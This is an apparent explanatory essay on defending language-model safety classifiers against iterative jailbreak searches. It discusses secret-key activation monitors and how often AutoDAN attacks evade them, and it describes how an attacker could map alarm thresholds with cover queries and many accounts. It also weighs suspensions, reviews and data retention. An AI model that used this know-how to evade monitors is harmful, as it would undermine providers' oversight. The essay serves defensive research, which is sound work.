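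Wrong answers also harm honest users directly. If the invented classifier randomly blocked 30% of requests in its near-threshold band, it would block about two of the seven harmful requests and 24 of the 80 honest ones. It already blocks 20 honest requests, so false positives would more than double. The attacker could resend a harmful request until it got through, since the chance of it being blocked three times in a row is only 2.7%.

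A provider can calculate the random choice from the request's text and a secret value, so that the same request always gets the same answer and the attacker learns nothing new by repeating it. The attacker would then have to send slightly different versions, each with its own random result, and average those results.

Noise is more useful when a stateful defence is also in place. An attacker who uses simple averaging sends 15 or 136 nearly identical queries instead of one, which makes the queries easier to group and gives the provider more scores to examine. Tondi and colleagues were right that random answers alone don't alert the defender, but the repeated queries they cause can alert it. An attacker can reduce that repetition with a method designed for noisy answers, such as PopSkipJump.

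Randomness can also increase leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. Lower temperatures, which make replies less varied, reduced the estimated leakage and made attacks take more queries. They suggest that varied replies expose more of what a model has learned. Random errors in a block-or-allow answer expose nothing the model has learned, so they reduce leakage.

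### Secret keys

A provider can also make the monitor itself unpredictable. Many guard models are public, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy without the provider seeing any queries. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with a secret key, a value only the provider knows.

The key determines a random direction in the language model's activation space. The researchers train the model so that its activations point in that direction when it gives a harmful answer and in the opposite direction when it gives a harmless one. The monitor measures how closely the activations match the secret direction and raises an alarm if the match is close enough. An attacker can build the same kind of monitor with a different key, but a prompt that evades the attacker's copy may not evade the original.

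Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with every monitor set to flag 1% of harmless answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that the monitors missed during AutoDAN, an automated attack. The attacker prepared without any monitor in the second column and practised on a substitute monitor in the third.

| Monitor | Undetected, no practice | Undetected, practice on a substitute |
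|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on activations, no key | 75% | 93% |
| Monitor with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The paper highlights the last column, where the secret key cuts the evasion rate by more than half. But practising against the wrong key lowered the evasion rate from 68% to 37%, so a sensible attacker would skip the practice. If we take the more successful version of the attack for each monitor, the evasion rate is 68% with the secret key and 88% to 93% without it, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

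Practising on several substitutes at once did not help the attacker much either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 led to harmful answers that evaded four monitors with different keys, and six of those also evaded a fifth. The training slightly reduced the model's performance, by 1.7 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and 2.2 on a programming test.

Aremu and colleagues claim these results only for an attacker who never learns what the real monitor decided. If the provider used the monitor to block answers, the attacker would learn something about the secret direction from every block, and could search for a way past the real monitor instead of practising on a substitute. A secret key would still prevent the attacker from preparing offline, so the search would have to take place on the provider's own system, where the provider can see the scores.

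### A visible alarm gives the attacker something else to search

An alarm based on near-threshold scores has the same problem. If the provider warns a user or closes an account as soon as the alarm goes off, the attacker learns that the recent queries looked suspicious. The attacker can then search for a pattern of queries that doesn't set off the alarm, as Feng and colleagues did when they used a defence's rejections to find out how different their images had to be.

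In the sequential test described earlier, five near-threshold queries in a row were enough to raise the alarm. An attacker could discover this by asking borderline but harmless questions from a new account until the provider closed it. With more accounts, the attacker could mix in different numbers of cover queries and see which ones stayed open. If there were 100 possible numbers, seven yes-or-no results would find the smallest number that kept an account open. The test's results vary by chance, so the attacker would have to repeat each trial several times, but a few dozen accounts might be enough, a small fraction of the total for someone who controls 20,000.

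The attacker wouldn't need to send anything forbidden during these trials, and the scores would look like those of an honest user with an unusual job. Once the attacker knew how many cover queries to send, they could begin the real search from other accounts.

A provider reveals less to an attacker if it delays its response. If it closes an account immediately after the fifth suspicious query, the attacker knows which query triggered the closure. If it closes accounts once a week, the attacker knows only that the trigger was among the past week's queries, of which there may be hundreds. But the delay also gives the attacker more time to keep searching.

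A monitor that raises a silent alarm gives the attacker no information until somebody acts on the alarm. If the monitor examines finished answers, keeping the alarm silent lets the harmful ones reach the attacker. Silence is less harmful with a near-threshold monitor because the classifier has already allowed the requests that the monitor counts. The provider can log and investigate these requests without changing what the user sees, and the silence lets no additional harmful answers through unless the provider would otherwise have stopped the account sooner.

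## What can a provider do when a search is suspected?

A silent alarm protects nobody until the provider acts on it. The provider can act on the account that triggered it, a group of similar queries, or the classifier itself. Each choice harms different people if the alarm is false.

| Response | Effect on a search | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | None at first, but it preserves the failed attempts | Storage, and some of the user's privacy |
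| Second check by a stronger classifier | Catches inputs that fool only the first classifier | Computing time and perhaps a short delay |
| Human review | May distinguish a search from a research project | Staff time, and a stranger reads the user's conversations |
| Lower threshold for the account or group | Undoes some of the attacker's progress | More refusals |
| Slower service | Makes the search take longer | Waiting, especially for automated work |
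| Blocking a group of similar queries | Turns every answer into a refusal | Refusals for everyone who asks about the subject |
| Suspending the account | Ends the search on that account | No service until an appeal succeeds |
| Misleading answers | Sends the attacker in the wrong direction | The user may act on false information |
| Retraining on the captured attempts | Closes the gap for all attackers | More refusals for everyone with similar requests |

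Slowing each account separately does little against an attacker who has many accounts. At one query a minute per account, a search as long as UK AISI's against Anthropic's classifiers would take about 15 months with one account, but 33 minutes with 20,000. If the provider applied the limit to all similar queries together, extra accounts wouldn't help the attacker, but honest users asking about the same subject would have to wait.

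Lowering one account's threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 on the invented classifier would raise an average honest user's refusals from 0.2% of requests to 1%. A biosecurity researcher with 30% of requests in the near-threshold band would have almost a third of them refused. The classifier would again refuse an attacker who had got the score down to 0.78, but the attacker might notice the change and realise that the account was under suspicion. If the attacker then got the score down to 0.59, the jailbreak would also pass comfortably on every account with the normal threshold.

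Deliberately misleading answers are the hardest response to justify, because a doctor treating a poisoning may send the same kind of borderline request as an attacker, and a wrong answer could harm the patient. Anthropic chose a more open approach for Fable 5. At launch, when the classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model answered it and Anthropic told the user about the switch. More than 95% of sessions in the company's early data involved no switch.

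### Matching the response to the evidence

Let p be the probability that a user is an attacker, B the benefit of a response if that is true, and C the harm it does if the user is honest. The response is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, put another way, when the odds p/(1 − p) are higher than C/B.

Suppose the provider believes that suspending an honest user does a tenth as much harm as suspending an attacker does good. It should then suspend a user only when the odds that the user is an attacker are better than 1 to 10. The minimum odds might be 1 to 1,000 for human review and 1 to 10,000 for a second automatic check. These ratios are invented, but most providers would probably put the three responses in that order.

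The earlier example had 10 million accounts, of which 100 belonged to attackers and 10,000 to biosecurity researchers. The near-threshold band contained 40% of attackers' queries, 30% of researchers' and 2% of ordinary users'. If an account's first query lands in the band, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are about 1 to 5,000, which already justifies the second check.

If the first four queries all land in the band, the account is one of about 2.6 attackers (100 × 0.40⁴), 81 researchers (10,000 × 0.30⁴) and 1.6 ordinary users. The odds that it belongs to an attacker are about 1 to 32, which justifies a human review but not a suspension. More scores of the same kind separate attackers from researchers slowly. Scores alone would take roughly 100 queries to bring the odds to 1 to 10.

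A minor response can therefore start with the first suspicious score, while a suspension needs evidence of another kind, such as what the requests were about. Human reviewers can provide that evidence, but this takes time. The sequential test described earlier would give this provider about 10,110 alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one full-time reviewer 42 weeks. If a stronger classifier first cleared 95% of the researchers, about 100 hours of review would remain.

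The second check must also be hard to fool. In one attack reported in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, the model that reviewed groups of queries blocked none of the attacker's groups, and the search succeeded on all 35 forbidden requests.

A provider can also make its alarms more reliable by finding out in advance who its borderline users are. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, including exemptions from the classifiers for some users with a legitimate need. Staff first examine the organisation's legitimacy, its record of following the rules and its information security. If vetting removed nine in ten researchers from the example, one alarm in 11 would be correct instead of one in 100. Exempt accounts are attractive to thieves, and Anthropic pays outside companies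 to watch for leaked access keys, particularly from exempt organisations.

### Blocks that hit other people

When a monitor blocks a group of similar queries, one person's queries can cause refusals for other users. In November 2026, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* reported that an attacker with 250 queries, 0.1% of traffic, could raise the monitor's false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

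The monitor already refused 3.5% of honest prompts, so the attack would bring the total to about 8.7%. If that increase applied to the whole stream of about 250,000 queries, each hostile query would cause around 50 more refusals of honest prompts. The attacker gets no forbidden answers, but may hope the provider will switch off a defence that annoys so many customers.

Most of the damage comes from making the block permanent and automatic. A provider could let blocks expire, or treat a suspicious group only as a reason to examine each new request more carefully. The original monitor by Brown and colleagues is closer to the second option, because a language model decides whether to refuse each request. Honest questions in a suspicious group can then still get answers, but an attacker may get useful answers too.

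Suspensions can also affect the wrong people. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Suspending the whole account would stop the thief but also cut off the customer's staff. Cancelling only the stolen key would do less harm, but it would require knowing which key was stolen.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

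Both companies can ban accounts, and UK AISI expects that repeated flags would usually lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes what happens after a filter blocks a response. The block triggers an automated review, and a person examines the case if necessary. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

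The biology reviews start from a blocked response, so they require a score above the threshold. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers on stored traffic to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers missed. These can be slower because no user is waiting for them, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that they don't allow the company to intervene right away.

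The delay matters less if the attacker needs many answers. Anthropic is most concerned about people without expert knowledge who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. In a public test of an earlier classifier, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. Even after they had answers to seven questions, the eighth took at least three hours of active work. An alarm raised only after the first success could still have stopped these four before they finished, but it would have been too late for an attacker who needed a single answer.

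A reviewer needs more than a list of scores to find out what a user is trying to do. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The person may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single request looks the same in both cases. Existing monitoring typically combined classifier results into measures such as a user's rate of violations, which would miss the difference.

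In one method, a language model first reduces each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that cites typical exchanges. The model also rates how harmful the activity appears, so that staff know which reports to read first. If staff agree that something looks wrong, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before deciding on a warning or a ban.

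Staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the quality of the reports on each user as a whole harder to measure. Anthropic's related system Clio summarises and groups conversations from many users, so it covers more users in less detail.

Summaries might work well with near-threshold scores, although this combination appears to be untested. Counting the scores takes very little computation, and a provider could use the counts to choose which accounts to summarise. The summary could then show whether the user had asked 20 different questions about toxicology or reworded one question 20 times.

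Once an attacker has found a jailbreak, the provider has to fix the classifier as well as suspend the account, because the attacker can use the jailbreak elsewhere or publish it. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often do this within one to ten days, but that more fundamental weaknesses might take weeks or months. If the provider has few examples of the attack, it can use a language model to write many variations and train the classifier to block them, a method Anthropic describes. This helps most against attacks that resemble the variations.

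In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Retraining on queries from a search that is only suspected would be riskier, because some of them would come from honest researchers. A classifier trained to treat those queries as attacks would block even more of the researchers' work.

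Anthropic has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale helps a provider decide how urgently to fix a known jailbreak. During a suspected search there is no finished jailbreak to rate, so the provider has to estimate both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be.

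UK AISI recommends monitoring that combines traffic from many exchanges. It shared its automated attack with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and says both companies have developed measures against it, but doesn't describe them.

None of these statements mentions using sub-threshold scores to detect a search. OpenAI says its abuse-detection logs may contain "classifier outputs" but does not specify whether these include the scores of allowed requests. The companies may well use such scores without announcing it, since a public description would help attackers avoid detection, and Anthropic removed sensitive details from its 2025 safeguards report before publishing it.

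### How much does the provider have to remember?

The sequential test needs to store just one number per account, the running likelihood ratio. The test for correlation needs a list of recent scores, and a cluster monitor needs a numerical representation of each prompt. Human reviewers and anyone who wants to retrain the classifier need the text of the prompts.

A provider could run an alarm on scores without keeping any prompts. But it couldn't later check whether an alarm was correct, and an honest user would find it hard to contest one. The scores could also still raise privacy concerns, because a measure of suspicion attached to someone's account may count as personal data even if the provider keeps no conversations. Data-protection laws generally require companies to have a reason for keeping personal data and to delete it when they no longer need it.

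Many business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic stopped offering this as standard for its most capable models when it introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the rule still applied to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic deletes the prompts and answers after 30 days unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud service.

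The argument for retaining data is that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic concludes that it can't detect such misuse if it analyses each exchange separately and discards it immediately. Stored data may also help honest users, because Anthropic uses it to identify and reduce false positives.

Anthropic reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found models with data retention difficult to use, though they generally understood the reasons for it. Some customers handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. A bank or hospital may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts if it lets another company store its data.

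OpenAI similarly keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or a need to prevent harm requires it, but approved customers can have their content excluded. After notifying a customer, OpenAI can withdraw this exclusion for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Under one form of this exception, it may store and review content that its classifiers detect as a possible violation. A request that scored just below the detection threshold would leave no stored text, so reviewers would see only the flagged requests in a search.

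OpenAI lists no data retention for abuse monitoring on its free moderation model, so it may have no record of an attacker who practises there.

Both companies are now trying to combine monitoring with privacy by letting customers hold the data. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can store its records in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for their internal applications, though its real-time classifiers still apply to that traffic.

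OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a comparable system, Private Safety Processing. The risks it is meant to address include people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

These designs suit a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants the warning and can investigate. They work less well if the customer is the attacker, since the warning then reveals that the search has been detected. Separate storage could also make it harder to piece together a search spread over several customers' accounts. The companies can reduce both problems by offering these designs only to vetted organisations.

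The longer a provider keeps its records, the longer an attacker has to spread out the search. Suppose the provider deletes old records every 30 days and its test starts afresh. An attacker with 20,000 accounts could send ten queries from each account per period, and about four in five accounts would avoid the alarm each time. If the attacker replaced the accounts that set it off, 660,000 queries would take a little over three months. The provider could make this attacker wait longer by storing everyone's conversations for longer, but for the sequential test it could delete the conversations and keep only the one number per account.
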